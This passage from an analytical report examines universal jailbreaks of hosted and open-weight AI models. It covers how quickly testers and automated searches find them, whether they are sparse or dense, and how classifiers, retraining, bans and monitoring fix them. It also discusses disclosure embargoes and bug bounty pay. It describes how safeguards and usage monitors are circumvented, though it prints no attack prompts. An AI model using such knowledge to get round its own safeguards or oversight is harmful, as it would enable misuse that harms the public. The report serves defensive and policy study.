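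Progress was uneven, and in December 2025 Davies gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into defences. The chance that somebody else finds a jailbreak therefore depends heavily on which company made the model and what the jailbreak unlocks.

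Protection against cyberattacks seems to have improved since then. The institute's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks took six hours rather than 10 minutes, though the two tests may not be closely comparable. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

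The pattern continued with the next model, GPT-5.6. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI acknowledges in the model's system card that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but the institute expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

An ordinary attacker would usually need longer than these experts, but can keep trying for months, and several groups may be trying at once.

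Automated search will probably shorten these times. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours, equal to about 80 years on a single GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI planned to continue the search after launch.

Few attackers could afford a search of that size, and they would also have to evade the developer's monitoring. Automation may therefore help developers more than attackers, as long as developers act on what they find. OpenAI used universal jailbreaks from its automated search to strengthen GPT-5.6's defences. It then used new training techniques for Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

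However, an automated search can be very cheap against a weakly defended model. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimates that an attacker with FAR.AI's tools could find a universal jailbreak by random search for about $58 in Grok 4.5 and $278 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attackers without those tools would face higher costs because they would have to build or obtain them first.

### Whether jailbreaks are sparse or dense

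Security researchers have long disagreed about whether finding and fixing software flaws does much good. Ozment's study was a reply to Eric Rescorla, who had argued that the long-term benefit was low. Fixing a flaw removes much of the risk if flaws are sparse, meaning there are only a few to find, but less if they are dense, because an attacker who loses one soon finds another.

Density also changes what a low rediscovery rate means. Suppose an expert takes seven hours on average to find any universal jailbreak of a model, and searches for 40 hours. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − e^(−40/7), or more than 99%. If the model has only one, this is also the chance of finding the one that somebody else is keeping secret. If it has 100 and they are all equally easy to find, the chance of finding that particular one is only about 6%. Keeping it secret would do almost nothing to stop the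 expert, who would probably find a different one.

The best evidence on how common universal jailbreaks are comes from the FAR.AI tests that Barton-Cooper and Gleave summarise. The testers tried 1,000 random combinations of simple techniques and found 63 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 18 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. When experts guided the choice of 500 combinations, the testers found 385 in Grok 4.5 (77%) and 231 in Gemini 3.1 Pro (46%).

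Many of these jailbreaks shared techniques, so there are fewer separate weaknesses than jailbreaks. FAR.AI's cost estimates allow for this by discounting near-duplicates. The experts also did best against the same models and in the same subject areas as the random search. Somebody with little expertise could therefore discover the same weak points, which makes these jailbreaks harder to keep secret.

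The density of jailbreaks can also vary by area within a single model. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it found them in every other area tested. Expert guidance had produced 10 for biology in the earlier Grok 4.3, but none in Grok 4.5. In the other areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. A developer can apparently make jailbreaks much rarer in one area without making them rarer in others.

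FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the models could still have many. When 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. There are more than 100 million ways to combine the techniques, so if the sample was representative, up to 300,000 combinations might still work, although many would be near-duplicates.

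There is also direct evidence that FAR.AI's method misses some jailbreaks. It found none in GPT-5.5 either, although British government testers had developed one in six hours. FAR.AI had deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be more powerful but are often more complex and expensive.

Duplicate reports could help researchers estimate how many jailbreaks a well-defended model has. Suppose one team finds 20 jailbreaks, another finds 30, and six are the same. A standard method, which biologists use to count fish in a lake, is to multiply the two numbers and divide by the overlap, which gives an estimated total of 20 × 30 / 6 = 100. The true total would probably be higher, because both teams are likely to find the easiest jailbreaks first.

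OpenAI and Anthropic could make a rough estimate like this from their bounty submissions, as long as they recorded who found each jailbreak and agreed on when two jailbreaks count as the same. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have published a duplicate rate.

For now, universal jailbreaks look dense in weakly defended models, where fixing one removes very little of the risk. In the best-defended models, they are rare enough that a simple search won't find them, but probably not sparse, since expert testers kept finding new ones in GPT-5.6 and expected to find more. Blocking a single jailbreak in these models may add only a few hours to a skilled attacker's work. The fix helps much more if it also blocks closely related jailbreaks.

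Secrecy is more useful against people who can't find a jailbreak themselves, such as the Boko Haram members who relied on foreign trainers. Keeping a jailbreak of a well-defended model secret could delay them for much longer than the few hours an expert would need. Secrecy offers far less protection when anyone can break the model with $58 and the right software.

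## Whether a jailbreak can be fixed, and how long disclosure should wait

Keeping a jailbreak secret only delays attackers, so secrecy helps most when the developer uses the delay to block the jailbreak. Anyone deciding when to publish needs to know how long a fix takes, whether it lasts, and what to do if the developer never makes one.

### Five kinds of fix

The developer of a hosted model has five main options:

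| Fix | Speed | Durability | Cost to innocent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain a safety classifier | Days to weeks | Until someone finds a variant it misses | More harmless requests blocked, at least at first |
| Train the model further | Weeks, or the next release | May weaken in later models | Varies widely between models |
| Ban accounts | As soon as the developer identifies them | Until the attacker opens another account | Occasional mistaken bans |
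| Monitor use more closely | As soon as staff know what to look for | As long as the monitoring continues | Few extra refusals, but less privacy |
| Withdraw the model | Immediate | Until the model returns | Everyone loses access |

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), by a team that included Anthropic researchers, suggests that retraining a classifier can work well. The team tested defences against six jailbreak strategies on three models. They took one successful example of each strategy and had a language model write 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained a classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests. The classifier cut the success rate of the same strategies by 99.6%, and of variants it had not been trained on by 93.6%.

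Producing more imitations improved the classifier greatly, while using a more capable model to write them made only a modest difference. A developer could therefore automate much of the work. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, but Peng and colleagues note that this may be partly because it was trained on harmless requests from the same collection they used for the test.

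The experiment has other limits. Its models are now old, and the variants were prepared in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the new classifier and adapt to it. The researchers also assumed that the developer would notice successful jailbreaks afterward. A finder's report makes that assumption unnecessary by giving the developer the example it needs.

Within 18 days of the government's intervention, Anthropic had a classifier ready for the jailbreak that Amazon reported in Fable 5. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often.

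Reducing that kind of over-blocking can take longer than the original repair. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Staff then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, asking experts about them, and retraining it on new examples. The August update let through many more everyday health questions and more clinical work. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers can't yet use the model for much of their work.

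A developer in a hurry can do something similar with a jailbreak, blocking too much at first and narrowing the block later. An embargo needs to cover only the first stage. But this fails if the jailbreak disguises requests so well that even a broad classifier doesn't recognise their subject.

Further training of the model has less predictable side effects. In OpenAI's tests on harmless questions about advanced biology, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused about 15%, GPT-5.4 about 30%, GPT-5.5 about 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1%. But between the last two models, the share of the most dangerous biology requests that got an unsafe answer rose slightly, from 4.2% to 5.7%. These figures are for the models without OpenAI's classifiers, which OpenAI trains separately so that they are less likely to share the model's weaknesses.

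Account bans work best against people who are still developing a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests in which government experts set off many warnings before they had a working universal jailbreak. Someone who copies a finished one from the internet would probably set off fewer, so publication weakens this defence. Bans can still help once someone is using a jailbreak, because each exchange with the model gives the developer another chance to notice the misuse. OpenAI expects that a person making a biological weapon would need repeated advice, and that a serious cyberattack would take dozens to hundreds of exchanges.

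A private report can also help a developer improve its monitoring before it has a better fix. OpenAI used universal jailbreaks from the British testers to measure and strengthen its monitors. In deliberately difficult tests, the monitors for GPT-5.6 still missed some high-risk cases, catching 94.8% in biology but only 80.6% in cyber.

### Google's position and the reply to it

Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google takes reports of harmful answers through its feedback buttons because the buttons record details, such as the model version, that staff need for "long-term, model-wide safety training". Piao and colleagues quote Google as saying that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", and OpenAI as saying that problems with its models can't be "fixed directly". The classifier experiment supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave,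 who think a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

Google and its critics can both be right, because Google is talking about changing how the model behaves and its critics are talking about putting a filter around it. A developer can build the filter in weeks and continue the slower work of changing the model afterwards.

OpenAI did roughly this before it launched GPT-5.6, despite the pessimism about direct fixes in its policy. Its best automated jailbreak at first let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test, but 0% after OpenAI added further protections. With the blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it managed without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak had not failed by confusing the model.

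Google's argument therefore doesn't justify excluding jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme, since a developer needs a report of the method to build the quicker fix. The argument is stronger if Google means that such fixes will never make a model completely secure. OpenAI's figure of zero applies to one attack, and British testers expected to find others like it.

CNAS (2026) similarly argues that developers can harden their defences enough to make attacks rare, but that jailbreaks are "not going away". It also observes that the advantage has shifted between attackers and defenders, and wants US agencies to meet developers every month to track the balance. If the balance changes that often, an embargo of the right length for one generation of models may be too long or too short for the next.

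### How long repairs have taken

The fastest documented repairs come from developers working closely with testers. OpenAI met the British testers of its biological safeguards about once a week from May to August 2025. On 3 June 2026, four private testing organisations gained access to GPT-5.6, and OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch. The system card is dated 9 July, so no repair took longer than about five weeks.

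At the other extreme, Inception reportedly still worked on Claude more than eighteen months after its publication, though Anthropic may have paid little attention to such a low-severity jailbreak.

These cases suggest that a motivated developer can block a particular jailbreak within days or weeks. They are a poor guide to how quickly a developer would respond to an independent researcher, because OpenAI had invited its testers and wanted to launch a product, and the US government had intervened over Fable 5. Developers also choose which fixes to describe publicly.

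Finders should be cautious about ending an embargo just because the developer announces a fix. British testers, for example, couldn't check the final version of OpenAI's fix for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A finder who can safely retry the jailbreak and a few close variants will have much better evidence than the developer's announcement.

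### Whether old jailbreaks return

A fix can also disappear when the developer releases a new model, which is more likely if the fix depends on the old model's inner workings. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced classifiers that check for patterns inside the model as it writes an answer. Those patterns differ between models, so OpenAI must train a new classifier for each model. A classifier that reads only the user's request is easier to move to the next model.

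There is little evidence on how often old jailbreaks work on new models. The DeepSeek case shows that they can, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that a developer can check for them before release.

A fixed jailbreak may work again if the next model loses the protection. This matters for the timing of publication because nobody can take back a published text, so attackers would already have the jailbreak. A finder could reduce this risk by publishing only a general description after the fix and giving the full text to the developers that need it for testing. Each developer could then run every reported jailbreak against a new model before releasing it.

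### What deadlines did in software

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu analysed the timing of disclosure in a 2008 paper. In their model, a public body decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The vendor bears only part of the harm to its customers, so it usually takes longer than is best for society. The public body can make the vendor hurry by shortening the secret period. Giving the vendor more time doesn't always produce a better patch.

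The vendor probably bears an even smaller share of the harm from a jailbreak, because many of the potential victims aren't its customers. By this reasoning, AI developers need a deadline more than software companies do. But the model also assumes that the vendor can produce a patch if it spends enough, which may not be true of every jailbreak.

In 2010, Arora and another group of colleagues found that disclosure sped up patching. They also found that vendors responded faster to more severe flaws, that open-source vendors were faster than others, and that vendors were slower when the disclosure didn't come from CERT/CC. An AI developer might likewise take a deadline more seriously if it came from an established coordinator.

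Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, has the best-known disclosure deadline. It gives each vendor 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor does so, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it publishes them when the 90 days run out (Google Project Zero, 2019). If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* allows only seven days, with a possible three-day extension.

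The team reached this rule partly by trial and error. In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days even when a vendor had fixed the bug early, hoping that vendors would release patches sooner to give users time to install them. Tim Willis of Project Zero, quoted in The Verge Today's *Google project zero 30 day grace period security bugs*, reported no significant change in how quickly vendors worked, so in 2021 the team explicitly added the separate 30 days for installation.

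Project Zero changed the policy again in July 2025, when Willis (2025) announced a trial. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the names of the vendor and product and the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. The team was worried about components such as chips, whose makers may release a fix long before phone companies include it in their phones. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives a mixed assessment of the change. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws reported to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January.

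A hosted model doesn't need the extra 30 days for installation, but the finder might still wait a week or two after the fix to check that it works. Given how long the documented repairs took, CERT/CC's 45-day deadline or Transluce's 60-day one should be enough for a developer that starts work promptly.

### An illustrative calculation

These numbers are invented, but they help show which facts matter. Suppose a public, unfixed jailbreak causes 100 units of harm a day, and one that only a single hostile group knows about causes 10 units a day. While the jailbreak is secret, such a group has about a 1% chance of finding it each day.

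If the finder publishes immediately and the developer needs 20 days to fix the jailbreak, the cost is 100 × 20 = 2,000 units. If the finder keeps the jailbreak secret until a fix arrives after *T* days, the expected cost is

10 × [*T* − (1 − e^(−0.01*T*)) / 0.01].

The part in square brackets is the average number of days the hostile group has the jailbreak before the fix. With *T* = 20, the average is a little under two days and the cost is about 19 units. If the developer has no deadline and takes 200 days, the average is about 114 days and the cost is about 1,135 units.

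| What happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Immediate publication, fix after 20 days | 2,000 |
| Embargo, fix after 20 days | 19 |
| Embargo with a 90-day deadline, fix on day 90 | 307 |
| Secrecy without a deadline, fix after 200 days | 1,135 |
| 90-day deadline missed, publication, fix 20 days later | 2,307 |

If the developer takes 200 days to fix the jailbreak under embargo, the harm is about 60 times as great as if it fixes it quickly. But immediate publication does more harm still, even if it gets the jailbreak fixed in 20 days. With these numbers, immediate publication is better only if the developer would otherwise take more than about 295 days.

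Publication might not speed up the repair that much. If it made the developer two and a half times as fast, in line with the software study, a repair that would have taken 200 days would take 80. The public jailbreak would then cause 8,000 units of harm, about seven times as much as if it had been kept secret.

A deadline is worth setting if it is likely enough to work. Suppose a developer would take 200 days to fix a jailbreak without a deadline. With a 90-day deadline, it either finishes on the last day or misses the deadline and finishes 20 days after the jailbreak is published. The deadline then reduces the expected harm if the developer has at least a 59% chance of meeting it. If publication wouldn't speed up the repair, that chance would have to be at least about 92%. Finders should therefore be less willing to publish the text of a jailbreak on a fixed date if they think the developer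 can't fix it than if they think the developer is merely slow.

### When to choose a short embargo, a long one or none

A short embargo makes sense when a fix is easy and attackers are likely to find the jailbreak soon. In the example, raising the discovery rate from 0.01 to 0.1 a day increases the harm from a 20-day embargo from 19 units to about 114. That is still far less than the harm from publication, but each further day of waiting adds nearly 10 units, so the developer should fix the jailbreak quickly and the finder has a good reason to set an early deadline.

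A longer embargo is better when the developer is making progress on a difficult repair. The finder can extend the deadline as long as secrecy still keeps most attackers from using the jailbreak. In the example, an extra day of secrecy causes at most 10 units of harm, while a day with the jailbreak public causes 100.

The case for publishing without an embargo is strongest when many attackers already have the jailbreak. Suppose their use of it causes 80 units of harm a day. A 20-day embargo would then allow 1,600 units of harm, and publication would be better if it got the jailbreak fixed in less than 16 days. Project Zero's seven-day limit for flaws under attack follows similar reasoning. With a hosted model, though, the finder should first ask whether an urgent private report would get it fixed as quickly. An embargo would achieve little if the full text were already circulating widely.

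### What the calculation leaves out

The most important thing the calculation leaves out is the effect on later cases. When a deadline passes, it may favour giving the developer more time, because publication would do so much harm. If finders always gave more time, developers would learn to ignore deadlines. Schneier's argument that private reports work only under the threat of publication is about this long-term effect, so a calculation about one jailbreak can't refute it.

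Finders may be able to keep some of that pressure without publishing the text. A finder could follow Project Zero's example and announce only that a named developer has had a report of a universal jailbreak for 90 days. Suppose this notice prompts a few more people to look for the jailbreak, raising the harm to 15 units a day until it is fixed. If the notice leads the developer to fix it 20 days later, the total harm is about 607 units, compared with 2,307 for publishing the text. If a developer that misses the deadline would take until day 200 to fix the jailbreak, the deadline is worth setting as long as the developer has about an even chance of meeting it.

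The calculation also leaves out other jailbreaks. If an attacker who loses one can find another in a few hours, repair and secrecy each prevent much less than 100 units of harm a day. The calculation includes only one hostile group, although several might find the jailbreak during a long embargo. It also omits how publication helps other developers protect their models and how a hurried fix blocks harmless requests.

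Finally, the calculation uses averages. The harm from a jailbreak related to biological weapons might be zero on almost every day and enormous on one. Nobody has the data to estimate that average, so someone who finds such a jailbreak might reasonably avoid publishing the text even if the formula slightly favoured publication.

### Open-weight models

None of the five fixes works on a downloaded copy of a model, because the developer can't retrain it, ban its user or see what the user asks.

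In the example, an embargo on such a jailbreak only postpones the harm. Waiting 90 days before publication prevents about 8,700 units of harm, but the public jailbreak then causes 100 units a day indefinitely, because no fix exists. Keeping the text secret permanently would limit the harm to at most 10 units a day.

The delay is worth more if the danger fades as people move to newer models. Suppose the daily harm from the public jailbreak falls by half every 180 days. Immediate publication would then cause about 26,000 units of harm in total, and waiting 90 days would prevent more than 7,000 of them. The danger could instead grow if criminals built the jailbreak into tools that anyone could use.

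The figure of 100 units may be far too high for many open-weight models, because a jailbreak adds little for anyone who can get a copy retrained to remove its safeguards. The finder has less reason to delay disclosure when more attackers can get such a copy.

An embargo with a fixed end is most useful when a jailbreak for an open-weight model also works on hosted models. Developers can fix the hosted models before the finder publishes anything, and companies that host the open-weight model can add filters during the same period. When the embargo ends, the finder still has to decide whether publishing the jailbreak's full text would make the downloaded copies more dangerous.

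## Whether higher bounties bring more jailbreaks to developers

Developers rely on outsiders to report the jailbreaks their own testers miss, and many of those outsiders think developers pay too little. No study has tested whether higher bounties would bring in jailbreaks that now go elsewhere. The closest evidence comes from software bounties.

### What developers pay

The largest bounty a developer publicly offers for a universal jailbreak appears to be OpenAI's $50,000, which covers only biology. OpenAI doubled it from $25,000 in July 2026. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. By April 2026 OpenAI had cut the test to five questions and dropped the fixed prize for several prompts, though it could still reward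 partial successes.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in 2024 and raised the limit to $25,000 in 2025. It doesn't appear to have published a higher figure since, and its open programme for cyber jailbreaks still pays nothing. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a prize fund of $300,000, but that is the total for a whole contest.

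Developers run separate bounties for ordinary security flaws, such as those that expose another customer's data. The table compares OpenAI's three programmes, using figures from OpenAI, Quinn (a reporter for the news site DIGIT) and Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

| OpenAI programme | What it covers | Highest award |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 |
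| Safety | Harmful behaviour by AI agents and similar problems, but not jailbreaks | $7,500 |
| Security | Critical flaws in core products | $30,000 before bonuses |
| Security | Exceptional critical flaws | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |

OpenAI therefore pays more for a universal jailbreak in biology than for most critical software flaws, but less than a third of its top security award. Its security awards have also risen faster. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that OpenAI raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI more than quadrupled the typical award for medium to critical flaws, and added bonuses for well-documented reports and for people who report often.

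### How much difference pay makes

The price elasticity of supply is the percentage change in the quantity supplied divided by the percentage change in the price. If the elasticity of bug reports is 0.2, doubling the bounty brings 20% more reports, while an elasticity of 1 means that doubling the bounty brings twice as many.

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, made the first academic estimate of how pay affects the number of valid reports submitted to bug bounty programmes. They used records from August 2014 to January 2020 from HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other firms. They tried to separate the effect of pay on each programme's monthly count of valid reports from other influences, such as the programme's age and the company's size. The elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2 at the median, which means that 10% higher pay would bring roughly 1% to 2% more valid reports.

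One explanation is that many finders aren't motivated mainly by money. Most worked part time, 27% were full-time students, and the median bounty was $800. A good report could earn a reputation among other hackers or impress an employer. Sridhar and Ng found this encouraging, because a company with a small budget could still get useful reports.

An elasticity of 0.2 is less encouraging for a developer that wants to buy many more jailbreaks. If a developer receives 10 a year at $25,000 each and doubles the bounty, it will receive 12 at $50,000 each. Its annual bill will rise from $250,000 to $600,000, an increase of $175,000 for each of the two extra jailbreaks.

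However, Sridhar and Ng had no measure of how serious the reported flaws were. If higher pay brought only a few more reports but much better ones, their data wouldn't show the improvement. This matters for universal jailbreaks because finding one in a well-defended model takes far more skill than finding a typical $800 flaw.

### Google's 2024 increase

Google's main bounty programme provides better evidence about serious flaws. In July 2024 it raised its top rewards by about 200%, from $31,337 to $101,010, while leaving those for its least important products mostly unchanged. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared the flaws reported before and after the increase. Their data covered 957 bugs from 487 researchers between January 2023 and December 2024.

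The programme received about 13 more bugs a month after the increase, a rise of 37%. But it is uncertain how much of this rise the higher rewards caused. When Wang and colleagues looked for a sudden jump in July 2024, they estimated 10 extra bugs a month, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 fewer to 28 more. The overall rise also disappeared when they left out bugs in Google's cloud products, which got their own programme that October.

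The response was clearer for some kinds of valuable bug:

| Type of bug | Bugs per month before | Bugs per month after | Rise in average reward paid | Elasticity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

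The overall elasticity is close to Sridhar and Ng's estimate, although the two studies used different methods and companies. The elasticity was highest, at 7.24, for bugs in Google's most sensitive systems, where reports rose from roughly one every three months to about three a month. Because there were so few of these bugs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 32. Reports did not change significantly in two other Google programmes that had kept their rewards the same, which makes it more likely that the higher pay caused the increase.

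The elasticity for severe bugs was only 0.24, meaning that a 10% increase in rewards brought in about 2.4% more of them. Google had raised its rewards most for particular targets. Finders moved toward those targets, and the share of reported bugs that were in Google's ordinary products fell by about half. If developers raise bounties only for biological jailbreaks, some skilled finders may likewise spend less time on cyber jailbreaks.

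Wang and colleagues also examined who found the extra bugs. Veterans, who had reported to the programme before, found more of the bugs in sensitive systems and wrote more of the exceptional reports. The number of newcomers each month barely changed, but a small group of them were much more productive than earlier newcomers. The researchers suggest that some finders are professionals, who earn much of their income from bounties and go where the pay is good, while others are incidental finders, who come across a bug while using a product and report it for a modest reward.

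Some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes. If so, part of Google's gain was a loss for its competitors. The same could happen if OpenAI outbid Anthropic for the few people who can jailbreak the best-defended models. The public would benefit only if higher pay led these people to search more or brought in others who weren't searching before.

OpenAI doubled its biology bounty on the same day that it made the programme permanent and added GPT-5.6, so a change in the number of reports could have had several causes. Its announcement also gave no count of earlier submissions. A developer could better test the effect of a higher bounty by raising it for one field, leaving it unchanged for another, using the same model in both, and publishing the results.

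### Hackers who could report or attack

Wang and colleagues compare their two kinds of finder with the three kinds of hacker in a 2024 theoretical model of bounties by Esther Gal-Or, Muhammad Zia Hydari and Rahul Telang. The model includes expert ethical hackers, less expert ethical hackers and malicious hackers. Each type has its own incentives and decides how much effort to make.

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* deals more directly with people who might either report a flaw or misuse it. In its model, a company first decides whether to offer a bounty and how large. The company and the hackers then search for a single flaw, and each chooses how hard to look. A searcher's chance of finding it first rises with their own effort and falls with everyone else's. Hackers differ in how much they could gain from misusing the flaw. Those who could gain less than the bounty report it, and the others attack.

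In this model, a bounty turns some potential attackers into reporters, which the paper calls attack diversion, and gets outsiders to do some of the company's searching for flaws. Attack diversion can make a bounty worthwhile even if outsiders aren't very good at finding flaws. A company gains most when it is bad at finding its own flaws, or when many hackers could be persuaded to report.

According to these results, a bounty improves security overall but may lead the remaining attackers to try harder. In some cases a company should lower its bounty as more cooperative hackers join, perhaps because they would find the flaw anyway. A promise not to sue researchers can also reduce the company's payoff, but that isn't a good argument against AI developers making one, because the promise may still protect the public.

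Two of the model's assumptions fit jailbreaks badly. The first is that the company bears the loss from an attack. A jailbreak mostly harms outsiders, so a developer that considers only its own losses will probably set the bounty too low. The model also assumes a single security flaw, which the company fixes as soon as someone reports it, but a weakly defended AI model may have hundreds of universal jailbreaks.

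### Whether bounties take sales from brokers

None of this shows that bounties take flaws away from exploit brokers. In the model, attack diversion follows from assumptions about how hackers behave. The studies of HackerOne and Google counted the reports that companies received, but nobody could count how many of the reported flaws would otherwise have been sold to brokers.

Some of the people who reported Google's 13 extra bugs a month may have searched for longer because of the higher reward, or written up bugs they had known about for months. Others may have stopped working on another company's products or turned down a broker. Google's records would look the same in each case. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check whether brokers had changed their offers during the study. They add that brokers often pay far more than bounties but want a much narrower range of bugs,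 so most of the people who reported to Google may never have had a broker's offer to turn down.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, offered Sridhar and Ng some indirect support for the idea that people who find flaws compare buyers. He doubted that everyone who reports flaws to bounty programs would refuse to commit a crime. Flaws at a social media company mostly yield stolen passwords, which sell for little on the black market, so the company's bounty can easily be the better offer. Flaws at a bank can lead to stolen accounts, which are worth more. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received fewer valid reports than others, as Stamos's account would predict, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and retailers and healthcare companies also received fewer.

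To measure how many flaws higher bounties divert from other buyers, researchers would need to know what finders had been offered elsewhere. They could survey finders anonymously about flaws they had sold, or persuade a broker to share its records from before and after a large rise in bounties. They would also have to establish that jailbreaks are sold to other buyers at all, since no broker appears to advertise a price for them.

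Bounties can hurt brokers even if none of their sellers start reporting to the developer instead, because someone else may report the same jailbreak or a similar one. This is most likely when jailbreaks are rare. If such reports double the daily chance that the developer blocks a jailbreak, they roughly halve its value to a buyer.

### Floods of reports

Higher bounties also attract people who send in worthless reports, and AI has made such reports very easy to write. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, says that Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source programme on 1 October 2026. Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the vast majority were invalid. Wang and colleagues had used this programme as one of their two comparisons, and Google had not raised its rewards in 2024,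 so high pay isn't necessary for a surge in invalid reports.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, dealt with the problem by paying trusted finders more. In July, GitHub (2026) announced a permanent programme for invited researchers, which pays from $1,000 for a minor flaw to $30,000 or more for a critical one. It also promised them faster replies and closer contact with its engineers. Other researchers can still use a public programme, but Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, reports that invited researchers earn about three to four times as much per report.

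Older data from Bugcrowd suggest why this might work. *Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) covers more than 480,000 submissions to Bugcrowd's programmes from 2012 to mid-2021. Only 18.5% of submissions to paying programmes earned any money, and the top 100 users earned 44% of the rewards. Compared with public programmes, invitation-only ones received a higher proportion of new, valid findings, but interest in them faded over time. Opening them to everyone brought in more reports, especially at first.

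The private biological bounties resemble GitHub's invited tier, but they have no paid public tier. A developer that invites only people it knows could miss newcomers like the ones who did well at Google. To find them, it could let anyone submit a jailbreak for a small reward, then invite the people whose jailbreaks work.

Invalid jailbreak reports may also be easier to reject than invalid software reports. If a bounty has a fixed set of test questions, as OpenAI's does, the developer can run the submitted prompt automatically and discard it if the model refuses. An expert still has to check the answers for accuracy, but only for prompts that the model doesn't refuse.

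### Many variants of one jailbreak

A flood of valid jailbreaks could cost a developer much more than a flood of invalid ones. FAR.AI estimated that someone with its tools could find a universal jailbreak in Grok 4.5 for about $58. If a developer paid $50,000 for every jailbreak of a model like that, a finder could make more than 800 times their costs, then submit a slightly different prompt for another payment. A developer should run such a search itself and fix what it can before it offers a large bounty. It should then pay outsiders for jailbreaks it missed.

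Anthropic's bounty programme for ordinary software flaws pays one bounty for all vulnerabilities that come from the same underlying problem, and only to the first person who reports it. The programme excludes jailbreaks, but a similar rule for them would stop a finder from collecting a separate reward for each version of one prompt. However, it is difficult to decide whether two jailbreaks have the same cause when there is no faulty line of code to point to.

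Paying only the first finder also has drawbacks. If three equally skilled teams compete for $50,000 and only the fastest is paid, each team earns about $16,700 on average. The losing teams may also have working jailbreaks that the developer won't buy, which gives them a reason to look for another buyer. Sridhar and Ng point out that slow repairs make this worse, because more people waste effort on a flaw that someone else has already reported.

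A developer could reduce both problems by judging variants after it has made a fix. It would pay the finder a small amount for confirming the weakness if the fix also blocks the variant, and more if the variant still works, because that shows the fix was inadequate. Finders would then gain little from submitting trivial changes, and the developer would learn how well its fix works against variants.

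### Disputes over grading

A high advertised bounty means little to finders who expect the developer to undervalue their work. Google's published rewards are maximums, and its staff decide the actual amount. After the 2024 increase, the average payment was about $4,200, or roughly 4% of the maximum. Most of the difference is due to less serious bugs, but a finder can't easily predict how Google will rate theirs.

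It is harder to agree on the severity of a jailbreak, since there is less experience to draw on. Anthropic's draft severity scale might help, but it rates public jailbreaks higher than confidential ones. A developer that paid according to the total score could pay more for a jailbreak that its finder had already published. When setting the reward, the developer should leave out the part of the score that depends on whether the jailbreak is public.

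OpenAI avoids much of this argument by setting the questions in advance and passing only prompts that clear them all. But a dangerous jailbreak may fail the test because of one question, and any payment is then at OpenAI's discretion. A developer could publish the amounts it pays for partial success and let an outside expert hear appeals. These changes would cost much less than doubling the bounty and might do more to convince finders that reporting is worth their time.

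### Whether a developer has to match a broker's price

Matching brokers' prices would be very expensive if a developer had to pay everyone the same. Suppose 20 people a year would report a jailbreak for $50,000 each, and a twenty-first would report one only if paid $1 million. Raising the bounty to $1 million for everyone would increase the annual bill from $1 million to $21 million, so the one additional jailbreak would cost $20 million.

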